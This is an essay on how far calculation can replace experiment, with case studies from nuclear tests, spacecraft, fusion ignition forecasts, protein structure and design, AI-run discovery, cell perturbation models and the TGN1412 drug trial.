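The uranium bomb's makers trusted its design because it was mechanically simple and they could check most of it piece by piece. They had tested the mechanism many times with uranium that couldn't explode. In early 1945, Otto Frisch's group had brought enriched uranium to the edge of a runaway chain reaction for a fraction of a second at a time, and the reaction had grown as theory predicted. The plutonium design needed a highly symmetrical implosion, which nobody could calculate reliably. When the physicists at Trinity bet on the yield, their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Oppenheimer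 guessed 300, and the result was about 21,000. Even after the test, he put the chance that the first plutonium bomb dropped in combat would underperform at about 12%, but he told the officers to ignore this possibility for the uranium bomb.

Enriched uranium was also scarce. By midsummer the United States had enough for only one bomb, and a test would have used it up. The decision did not depend on Trinity either, since a ship carrying parts of the uranium bomb left San Francisco within hours of the Trinity test.

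Los Alamos had hoped to use the simple design for plutonium as well. The chemist Glenn Seaborg warned that plutonium from reactors might emit too many stray neutrons for this, but nobody could say how many. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first small samples and found far too many, so the laboratory dropped the plan and avoided a failed full-scale test. The laboratory had to rely on calculation alone to rule out the danger that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but for the uranium bomb it used calculation mainly to connect the results of separate experiments.

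### A landing and an unfolding

NASA faced a similar problem with its Mars rover Curiosity, which weighed about 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. Its engineers designed a "sky crane", a rocket-powered stage that would lower the rover to the ground on cords about 7.5 meters long and then fly off. They could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is more than two and a half times as strong as on Mars and the air is roughly a hundred times as dense.

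Engineers could test the parts of Curiosity's landing system separately. They opened the parachute in a huge wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet, and practiced setting a full-size rover down on its wheels. They then simulated thousands of landings, each with different winds, air densities and equipment errors. In August 2012 Curiosity landed on Mars about 2.4 kilometers from the center of a target area 20 kilometers long. The only known damage was to a wind sensor, probably from stones thrown up by the engines.

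NASA later learned that its low-speed parachute tests had been less informative than they seemed. In 2014 and 2015, two larger parachutes of a newer type tore apart in supersonic tests high in the atmosphere, under much smaller loads than such parachutes had survived at low speed. NASA therefore used small rockets to test the parachute for its next rover, Perseverance, at supersonic speed before the landing.

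The European Space Agency also relied on simulations for its lander Schiaparelli, which crashed on Mars in 2016. The team knew the laws of motion, but the simulations underestimated how violently the lander would swing under its parachute. The swinging overloaded a sensor for about a second. The onboard computer then calculated that the lander was below ground level and released the parachute almost four kilometers up. Nobody could watch and correct the landing from Earth.

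The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court, and then its main mirror, on the way to a point 1.5 million kilometers away, where no astronaut could repair it. NASA counted 344 items, most of them involved in the unfolding, where any one failure could have ended or badly damaged the mission. Everything opened correctly within two weeks of the launch in December 2021.

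Webb was tested extensively before launch, so its success does not show that calculation can replace experiment. Engineers repeatedly unfolded the real sunshield and mirror on the ground, using weights and pulleys to offset gravity. They kept the telescope in a giant vacuum chamber for about three months, much of that time near its operating temperature. Practice runs exposed tears in the sunshield, and a shaking test loosened some of the sunshield's screws. Engineers had to rely on calculation only for the remaining differences between these tests and space. Even so, a micrometeoroid in May 2022 bent one mirror segment more than the team's models had allowed for.

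NASA had been less careful with the Hubble telescope, which it launched in 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape. Technicians had misassembled the instrument that checked the mirror, and NASA had decided against a test of the complete telescope that would probably have revealed the mistake.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb yielded 15. They had treated one component of the fuel as practically inert, so their calculations left out a reaction that released a lot of extra energy.

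The probability of that reaction follows from the laws of nuclear physics, so in principle this was an uncomputed consequence. Nobody in 1954 could have calculated the probability from basic theory, but a laboratory experiment could have measured it. The designers could have found their mistake that way, without exploding a bomb, if they had suspected that the reaction mattered.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test, deny that the yield came as a complete surprise. The scientists running the test had asked the designers for a maximum yield as well as a best estimate, and a message of 18 February gave them an upper limit high enough to include the actual yield of 15 megatons. The scientists used the maximum to decide how to protect people and the best estimate to decide how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had used an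 even higher limit of his own to plan how far aircraft should be from the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

Such limits don't always hold. Five weeks later, the designers of another Castle bomb, Koon, expected a yield of about 1 megaton and gave a range of 0.33 to 3.5 megatons, but a design defect reduced the yield to 0.11 megatons.

Most of the harm from Bravo came from radioactive fallout, which reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik and overexposed about 665 islanders. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told the press that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet show that the wind forecast was off by only about ten degrees at the heights that mattered, a normal error but in the wrong direction.

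They also deny that the unexpected yield was to blame. A 7-megaton bomb later in the series sent its cloud up to about 29 kilometers, and within ten minutes the cloud was over 70 kilometers across, similar to Bravo's. The atolls would therefore have received fallout even if Bravo had yielded what its designers expected. The forecasters erred by giving too little weight to debris from the top of the cloud, in the stratosphere.

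They had little relevant experience to go on. Months before Bravo, naval scientists scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada. Bravo turned out to be almost 14,000 times as powerful. Under the usual rule, distances grow with the cube root of the yield, so they should have been

(15,000 / 1.1)^(1/3) ≈ 24

times as great. The scaled map showed the inhabited atolls well outside the dangerous area, and it still did so when scientists repeated the exercise afterwards with the true yield. The planners had not put much confidence in the method, because the winds over Bikini were more complicated than in Nevada and the ground was wet coral, not dry desert soil. An explosion of about 10 megatons in 1952 had told them little, because most of its fallout came down in open ocean.

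The physics of falling dust was already known, but nobody could calculate how the cloud from a bomb as large as the one tested in 1954 would distribute its debris. Only bombs of about that size produced such clouds. In 1956 aircraft flew through some of them and found the head of the cloud five to ten times as radioactive as the stem. The planners could still have acted safely in 1954 without this knowledge. Before the first Bikini tests in 1946, the Navy had temporarily moved the people of Rongelap because nobody knew where the contamination would go. In 1954 the planners let the islanders stay because the forecasters thought they could predict where it would go.

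### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The yield was close to the design value, but the explosion's effects on its surroundings were surprising.

The Starfish Prime nuclear test, conducted in space above the Pacific in 1962, produced an electromagnetic pulse so much stronger than expected that many of the instruments meant to measure it went off scale. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometers away, the pulse put out some 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link. The physicist Conrad Longmire worked out the main cause afterwards. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate together. Earlier predictions had relied on other, weaker effects. Physicists had known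 each step of Longmire's explanation for decades, so a superintelligence might well have predicted the pulse without a test.

The explosion also trapped electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, forming an artificial radiation belt. That spring, President Kennedy had told reporters that James Van Allen, who discovered the natural belts, did not expect the test to affect them. Over the following months, the new belt contributed to the failure of at least six satellites, including Telstar 1, the first commercial communications satellite, which NASA launched the day after the test. Some of the electrons remained for five years.

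Three small explosions in 1958 had already shown that electrons could be trapped this way, but the two whose yields are best known released only one or two kilotons, roughly a thousandth of the energy of Starfish Prime. People did not foresee how many electrons would end up in long-lasting orbits, or how slowly they would disappear. The Air Force had a satellite built in sixty days to measure the radiation, and its data showed that the radiation was fading much more slowly than expected.

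The scientists knew they were outside the range of their data. The project officer's report described the models from 1958 as too uncertain to extrapolate to other heights and yields, and gave this as a reason for more tests. They learned a great deal from Starfish Prime, but they ran it where other people's satellites were also orbiting.

### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, offers a better record of how calculation improves, because researchers there have compared predictions with results for more than a decade. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder then emits X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, its fusion reactions heat it further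 and it ignites. Ignition is usually defined as a gain above 1, meaning that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

Calculations had been too optimistic from the beginning. In 1972 John Nuckolls and colleagues suggested that about a kilojoule of laser light might be enough to break even. Livermore's lasers reached 10 kilojoules in 1977 and 120 in 1984 without igniting anything, and NIF later delivered nearly 2 megajoules. When NIF's ignition campaign began in 2009, the laboratory had much better computer codes, which its physicists had checked against experiments on the earlier lasers. The codes predicted that the planned capsules would ignite. When the campaign ended in 2012, the best shots had released only a few kilojoules, well under 1% of the laser energy.

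Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce part of a later study that explains one of these failures. In a simulation without flaws, a shot from March 2012 produced 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons. The real shot produced 4.2 × 10¹⁴, about eighty times fewer. Physicists then added the known flaws to the simulation one at a time:

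| Flaw added to the simulation | Neutron yield falls by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Rough capsule surface | 5 |
| Uneven X-rays | 8 |
| Membrane holding the capsule | 15 |
| All flaws, in two dimensions | 30 |
| All flaws, in three dimensions | 50 |

The membrane was only about a ten-thousandth of a millimeter thick, and the designers had not expected it to matter much. Individually, the three flaws would have reduced the yield by factors of 5, 8 and 15. If they had acted independently, the combined reduction would have been a factor of 600, so it wasn't enough to study each separately. Even the three-dimensional simulation gave over 40% more neutrons than the real shot, although the shot's result was already known when the simulation was run.

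Over the next decade, the researchers removed one obstacle after another. In 2013 they changed the timing of the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable. The membrane then did much less damage, but in simulations of one shot that year, the uneven X-rays alone reduced the yield by a factor of 20. The researchers later replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones, put less gas in the cylinder and made the capsules larger. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the energy the lasers had delivered. Attempts to repeat it released at most about half as much.

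The failed repeats used the same design as the 2021 shot, so their results showed how much small flaws could matter. A Livermore team used them to make a forecast for the next design. According to Kustowski and colleagues, the team first trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations with different flaws. This network served as a surrogate for the full code, which could not feasibly do the roughly one million runs needed for the next step. The team then used the network to find combinations of flaws that would reproduce the measurements from the 2021 shot and its repeats, which gave a probability distribution for the flaws a future shot might have. Finally, it adapted the network to the new design with a few dozen new simulations, drew many sets of flaws from the distribution, and counted how often the simulated shot ignited.

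The forecast assumed that flaws would be about as common in the new design as in the old one. This was reasonable because the new design used a slightly thicker capsule and only 8% more laser energy (2.05 megajoules instead of 1.9). The same assumption would have been much harder to justify for an entirely different machine.

On 5 December 2022 the new design released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. The team's forecast before the shot probably put the chance of ignition at about 50%. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts the forecast presented to the laboratory's leaders a few days earlier at 50.2%. Kustowski and colleagues give 48%, and the abstract of a talk, Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, gives around 50%. News reports often give 74% instead, and the abstract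 of the team's *Science* article, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), says the team predicted ignition before the experiment with a probability above 70%. The 74% seems to come from a version of the model that the team improved after it knew the result. Kelli Humbird, one of the physicists, explained in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from about 50% to 70%.

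A forecast of roughly even odds was still informative. The same method gave the 2021 design a 17.3% chance in Livermore's account and 7% in that of Kustowski and colleagues, so the team had good reason to think the new design was much better. But one successful shot is only a weak test of the forecast. A success is about three times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 17%. It is only about 1.5 times as likely at 74% as at 50%. Humbird herself warned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". In November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues reported that further shots with the higher laser energy had also agreed with the predictions, which is better evidence.

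The forecasts became accurate mainly because the team could learn from experimental results. Kawamoto's *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (2021) describes an earlier model that combined simulations with measurements and cut prediction errors from as much as 110% to less than 7%. Forecasts for new designs are still broad. For one untested design, Kustowski and colleagues calculated that half of all shots would release between 2.8 and 7.3 megajoules.

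Part of this uncertainty comes from differences between individual capsules and laser pulses. In April 2025 a shot released a record 8.6 megajoules, though an earlier shot with the same design had released only 5. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the difference to a better capsule and more accurate laser delivery. More computing power would not have revealed a capsule's defects before anyone inspected it.

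The failures of 2009–2012 were different, because they came largely from consequences of known physics that the codes didn't compute, having simplified the physics to make the calculations manageable. A superintelligence with much more computing power might have noticed the problem with the membrane before the first shot, and I see no strong reason to think it would have needed ten years to reach ignition.

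 It would still have needed some shots to learn how often real capsules and laser pulses fell short of the design.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

NIF's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without exploding them. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,054 tests. Since then, its weapons laboratories have relied on computer simulations, experiments on parts and materials, and inspections of weapons from the stockpile. For decades their directors have reported each year that the weapons did not need a new explosive test.

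Here, calculation has replaced a once-routine kind of experiment. It can do so because the laboratories have already exploded the designs they are studying. They adjust their codes to reproduce the old results, then calculate whether aging or a replacement part would change the outcome.

The weapons laboratories also measure whatever they can. For example, the plutonium in a weapon slowly damages itself through radioactive decay, and nobody had plutonium old enough to show a century of damage. The laboratories made some samples age faster by mixing in a type of plutonium that decays more quickly. In 2006 JASON, an independent group of scientific advisers, reviewed the results and concluded that the plutonium parts in most types of weapon would last at least a hundred years.

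A code adjusted to fit old tests is less trustworthy for a design unlike any of them, because the adjustments may hide errors that cancel out in the old designs. When JASON reviewed a proposed new warhead in 2007, it found that the laboratories needed more experiments and analysis before they could certify it without a nuclear test. Even for the old designs, outsiders can't easily judge whether the program has succeeded, because the parts have passed many checks but nobody has compared a prediction for a complete aged weapon with an actual explosion.

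### Which cases people remember

None of this gives a failure rate, because people remember disasters much better than uneventful successes. Suppose people relied on calculation in 1,000 first trials and 50 of them went badly wrong. If historians write about 40% of the failures but only 2% of the successes, readers will hear of 20 failures and 19 successes. They will conclude that calculation fails about half the time, when the true rate is 5%.

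Failed predictions are often better known than successful ones. Castle Bravo is famous, but few people have heard of Nectar, the last bomb in the same series, whose yield was within 10% of the prediction. Medicine probably has the same bias, since a few disastrous drug trials are much better known than the thousands that went smoothly. Aircraft engineers also make good predictions of the load at which a new wing will break. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke at 154% of the highest load expected in service, just above the required 150%. The wing of the Airbus A380 broke at about 145% in 2006. The shortfall was only about 3%, but Airbus had to break a wing to find it, and then strengthened the design.

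Other biases make calculation look better than it is. People tend to skip tests when they are confident, as Los Alamos did with the uranium bomb, so the untested cases are easier than average. Tests also catch many mistakes before they cause well-known failures. If NASA had launched the Webb telescope without practicing, the tears in its sunshield might have ended the mission, and people would now cite it as an example of misplaced trust in calculation. Secrecy may hide other failures, especially in weapons programs.

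These biases matter less when the question is how predictions fail. In most of the failures here, people calculated correctly but left something out, such as a reaction, the debris in the stratosphere or the membrane around a capsule. Running the same calculation more precisely would not have helped. A better reasoner might have thought of more of these things, but it would also have needed a way to judge when its list was complete.

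| Case | Prediction | Outcome | Earlier testing | Main ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb, 1945 | 12,000–20,000 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons | Parts and chain reaction, but no full test | None that mattered |
| Castle Bravo, yield | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons | Earlier bombs of other designs | Uncomputed consequences: an omitted reaction |
| Castle Bravo, fallout | Inhabited atolls safe | About 665 islanders overexposed | Little useful data from large surface explosions | Uncomputed consequences: debris in the stratosphere |
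| Starfish Prime, 1962 | Weaker pulse, minor effect on radiation belts | Damage in Hawaii, at least six satellites lost | A few poorly measured explosions in 1958 | Uncomputed consequences |
| NIF, 2009–2012 | Ignition | Well under 1% of the laser energy | Smaller lasers | Uncomputed consequences and unknown particulars |
| NIF, December 2022 | About a 50% chance of ignition | Ignition, with a gain of 1.5 | A decade of shots, including repeats of a similar design | Unknown particulars, expressed as probabilities |
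| Curiosity, 2012 | Safe landing within the target area | Landed 2.4 km from its center | Nearly every part, but not the full sequence | Unknown particulars, covered by safety margins |
| Webb, 2021–2022 | Full unfolding | Full unfolding | Repeated unfolding on the ground | None that mattered for the unfolding |
| Stockpile simulation, since 1992 | Old designs still work | No full test to compare | 1,054 explosions, then tests of parts | Unknown particulars, such as aging |

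## Can biology be worked out without new experiments?

Nobody has a complete list of the parts of a living cell, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo knew all the components of their bomb, even though they misjudged one. Biologists have no reason to expect new laws of physics in a cell, so they are mainly missing particular facts about what evolution happened to produce.

Paracetamol, for example, is a safe painkiller for people at normal doses but can kill a cat. Cats have only a broken copy of a gene for an enzyme that helps clear the drug from the body. No law of physics implies this. Someone with the cat's genome might work it out, but the genome itself has to be measured.

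The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it takes nearly 800 megabytes to store, compared with a few kilobytes for the equations of fundamental physics. Laboratories can now read a genome in about a day, which makes it one of the easier kinds of biological data to obtain. But a genome doesn't list how much of each protein a liver cell contains or which proteins stick together. These facts may follow from the genome, the contents of the egg and the surroundings, but nobody can calculate them, so biologists have to measure them too.

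A project at the J. Craig Venter Institute shows how much can remain unknown about a cell even when its DNA sequence is completely known. Clyde Hutchison and colleagues wanted to build a bacterium with as few genes as possible. They based their first design mainly on existing knowledge of what the genes did, and it didn't produce a living cell. They then inserted DNA at random places in the genomes of living bacteria, disrupting genes to find out which ones the bacteria needed. After three rounds of design and testing, they had a cell with 473 genes, which they reported in 2016. They had chosen all of its DNA but could not say what 149 of the genes did.

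### What AlphaFold learned from

The strongest case for inference in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape to do its job. AlphaFold 2 uses the sequence of amino acids to predict where each atom ends up. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted structures that experimenters had solved but not published. Its median error for the backbone of the chain was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while solving a single structure by experiment can take months or years.

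AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 structures in 2020, the result of half a century of laboratory work. At the commonly quoted $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold doesn't simulate the folding or search through the possible shapes, although predicting a protein's shape had looked like it would require enormous calculations. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes.

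AlphaFold also uses databases with billions of protein sequences from many kinds of organisms. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one larger may spoil the fit unless another mutation makes its neighbor smaller. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they are close in space. Mutation and natural selection have in effect run a vast number of experiments, and sequencing reveals which variants survived. DeepMind found that AlphaFold 2 became much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

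So AlphaFold has made new experiments unnecessary for many questions about structure, but only because there were so many relevant old ones. It does worse on questions that the archive answers less directly:

- **Motion.** Many proteins work by changing shape. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two folds. The programs succeeded for 35% of those that had probably been in their training data and for only one of seven that had not.
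- **Mutations.** One wrong amino acid can stop a protein from folding. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold 2 several sequences with such mutations, and it predicted nearly normal structures.
- **Binding.** AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins hold other molecules. Matthew Masters and colleagues tested it and three similar programs on an enzyme that holds the fuel molecule ATP in a pocket. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with the smallest kind, which removed most of what held the ATP in place, and the programs still put the ATP there.
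- **Unfamiliar cases.** Peter Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all published after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell steeply as the structures became less similar to the training data.

These weaknesses may not last. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of this last kind, but it did not disclose the method. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, which predicts the range of shapes a protein takes. They trained it on a large set of simulations and about half a million laboratory measurements of protein stability, so new experiments as well as simulation supplied much of what the old data lacked.

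### Fewer trials for each success

Protein designers run the prediction backwards and look for a sequence that will do a chosen job. Their hit rate is the share of computer-made designs that work when built and tested. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed small proteins to stick to chosen targets. It tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs per target, and usually well under 1% worked. A year later the group's program RFdiffusion reached a hit rate of 19% across five targets. BindCraft, which another team published in *Nature* in 2025, had hit rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

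Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported testing up to 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the targets had at least one design that worked. According to the company, less than 0.1% of designs from earlier computational methods had bound.

Enzymes are harder still to design, because they have to speed up a reaction as well as hold the right molecule. Early computer-designed enzymes sped up reactions only weakly, and chemists improved them through many rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed enzymes for a standard test reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to perform. The group tested several dozen designs, and a few worked. The best was about a hundred times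 as efficient as earlier designs of this kind, and a further change, also designed by computer, made its efficiency comparable to that of many natural enzymes.

General-purpose AI models can now run such projects. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models achieved hit rates of over 20% across 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) says that the designs worked for 14 of the targets. Enterprise DNA (2026), a software vendor, counts 354 hits from 1,320 designs, or 27%. Most of the targets were standard benchmarks that other designers had already studied extensively, so the models were working on fairly familiar problems.

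If each design succeeds independently with probability h, the number a designer must test for a 95% chance of at least one hit is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h).

| Hit rate | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 16% | 18 |
| 27% | 10 |
| 90% | 2 |

Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 16% therefore saves nearly 3,000 tests, while raising it from 27% to 90% saves eight. Most of the benefit comes long before anyone can skip testing. Even at 90%, the designer doesn't know which designs will fail.

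The formula is also too optimistic, because designs for the same target tend to fail together. Among Claude's 15 targets, the hit rate ranged from zero to 90%. The campaign tested an average of 88 designs per target. If each design had an independent 27% chance of success, the chance of 88 failures in a row would be about one in a trillion. The designs for the target with no hits must have shared some mistake, and more designs of the same sort would probably have repeated it. Only the laboratory tests showed which target this was.

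A hit is also far from being a drug, because it usually means only that the protein binds to its target in a laboratory assay. A drug must avoid binding to thousands of other proteins, remain stable, and not provoke the immune system. If a design had to meet ten such requirements and had an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it would have about a 35% chance of meeting them all.

Rising hit rates are strong evidence that better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed. To skip the final experiment, a designer needs good grounds for believing that the probability of success is high enough for what is at stake. If the test is cheap, there is little reason to risk skipping it.

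### An enzyme system in old data

Sometimes the answer to a biological question is already in a database. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had found one such answer "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

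*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours they narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed that the gene for the enzyme sits beside a long row of evenly spaced repeats in some viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the arrangement ART. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (The Indian Express) notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the repeats and an additional protein next to the enzyme.

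Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that his group had studied the enzymes for four years and identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement. He also says he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access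 to them.

Anthropic's own preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites session transcripts in which Claude spots the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team had separately described a comparable system. The transcripts are evidence that the agent did the analysis, but they can't show what the model absorbed in training. Independent discovery is possible, but outsiders can't yet determine whether it happened.

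The finding supports the claim that a good reasoner can get more out of old data, whoever deserves the credit. According to The Insider, Mestre says his group and Anthropic's agents both drew on data from the same 2022 experiment. But nobody yet knows what ART does. Human scientists did Anthropic's laboratory work, and the results only suggest that ART might be programmable like CRISPR.

### Predicting what a cell will do

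Predicting how a whole cell responds to an untested change is harder. Biologists can turn a chosen gene up or down and measure the activity of thousands of other genes. A "virtual cell" is a model that would predict the result of such a perturbation. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs, and hundreds of cell types, so laboratories can't test every combination.

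Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, already trained on data from millions of cells. The first test used an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were given the effects for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the effects for the other half.

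The simplest method compared with the deep-learning models predicted the combined effect of two genes by multiplying their separate effects. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the prediction is that turning up both will multiply it by six. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this rule.

The rule is hard to beat because it is nearly always about right. The full data contained 5,035 clear departures from it out of a possible 124,000, or 4%. These departures are what a biologist would most want to predict, and the rule can't predict any of them. The deep-learning models did no better at finding them than a baseline that assumed the cell wouldn't change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effect, and were usually wrong when they did.

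In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None consistently did better than using the average response to all the other perturbations as the prediction. A simple linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line consistently outperformed everything else. Training on large collections of ordinary cell data helped only slightly.

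Observing undisturbed cells may not replace experimenting on them. The activity of two genes may rise and fall together because one controls the other or because a third controls both. More observations of the same kind may fit both explanations, but turning one gene off can tell them apart.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, but other comparisons had similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. However, *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports a deep-learning model that outperformed several rivals at predicting the results of unseen experiments. That model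 learned from many earlier perturbation experiments, which fits the finding that such data improve predictions.

The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, ran a public contest on the problem in 2025, for which it perturbed 300 genes in human stem cells. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), contestants received the results for 150 of the genes, and the final test used 100 others. More than 300 teams made final submissions. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines, and almost all did worse than the baseline on average error. The models did improve at telling perturbations apart and at identifying which genes would respond. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Another team describes in Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) how it finished 15th with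 a simple model from 1970.

Results from 2026 have so far changed little. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this result on four datasets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* is more cautious, citing newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures and concluding that "the jury is still out".

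The 2026 contest should be more informative. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that contestants must predict how six cell lines respond to perturbations without seeing any perturbation data from those lines, and that the winners will be announced in November. Even this may not be a fully untested regime because, as *VCBench* (2026) points out, an unseen cell line may closely resemble one in the training data.

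### Safe in monkeys

A drug has to work in a whole body, and nobody has listed all the ways that cells affect each other or that species differ. On 13 March 2006, doctors at a clinical trial unit in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. It was meant to activate T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system, by binding to CD28, a protein on their surface.

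The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no apparent harm in monkeys. Within about 90 minutes they had headaches, nausea and fever. Their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals, and all six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

TeGenero had good reason to trust its monkey tests, because the part of CD28 that the antibody binds is identical in monkeys and humans. But in 2010 researchers at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported that one type of T cell, the effector memory cell, carries CD28 in people but loses it in the monkeys used for the safety tests. The cells that probably caused most of the harm in the volunteers therefore couldn't respond in the monkeys. The antibody had also looked harmless in earlier tests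 on human blood, because human T cells in a dish barely react to it when it floats freely. After the trial, the same institute discovered that they react strongly when it is fixed to a surface.

This was an unknown particular, and it's hard to see how anyone could have deduced it from the monkeys' good health. But a short calculation would have called for more caution. For a man of 70 kilograms, the dose was 7 milligrams, which gives a concentration of about 19 nanomoles per liter in 2.5 liters of blood plasma. The antibody occupies half of the CD28 molecules at K = 1.9 nanomoles per liter, so the share occupied should have been about

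C / (C + K) = 19 / (19 + 1.9) ≈ 91%.

A first dose that engages nine-tenths of its targets isn't small, even if it is a tiny fraction of the monkeys' dose. An official British inquiry later recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people. The trial's doctors had also injected the volunteers about ten minutes apart, too soon to learn anything from the first man's reaction.

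A superintelligence would surely have done this calculation, and might have asked for a better test on human cells. It could have avoided the disaster without knowing about the memory cells, but it would still have had to find out what a safe dose does. When another company revived the antibody some years later, it began at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and raised it slowly, and no similar reaction occurred.

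### The record in clinical trials

Disasters like this are very rare, but disappointments are normal. The American industry group BIO and its partners followed drug programs from 2011 to 2020. About 52% passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group. Only 29% of those that continued passed Phase 2, usually the first real test of whether the drug works. About 58% then passed Phase 3, which compares the drug with a placebo or existing treatment in many patients, and regulators approved 91% of the rest. Multiplied together,

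0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%.

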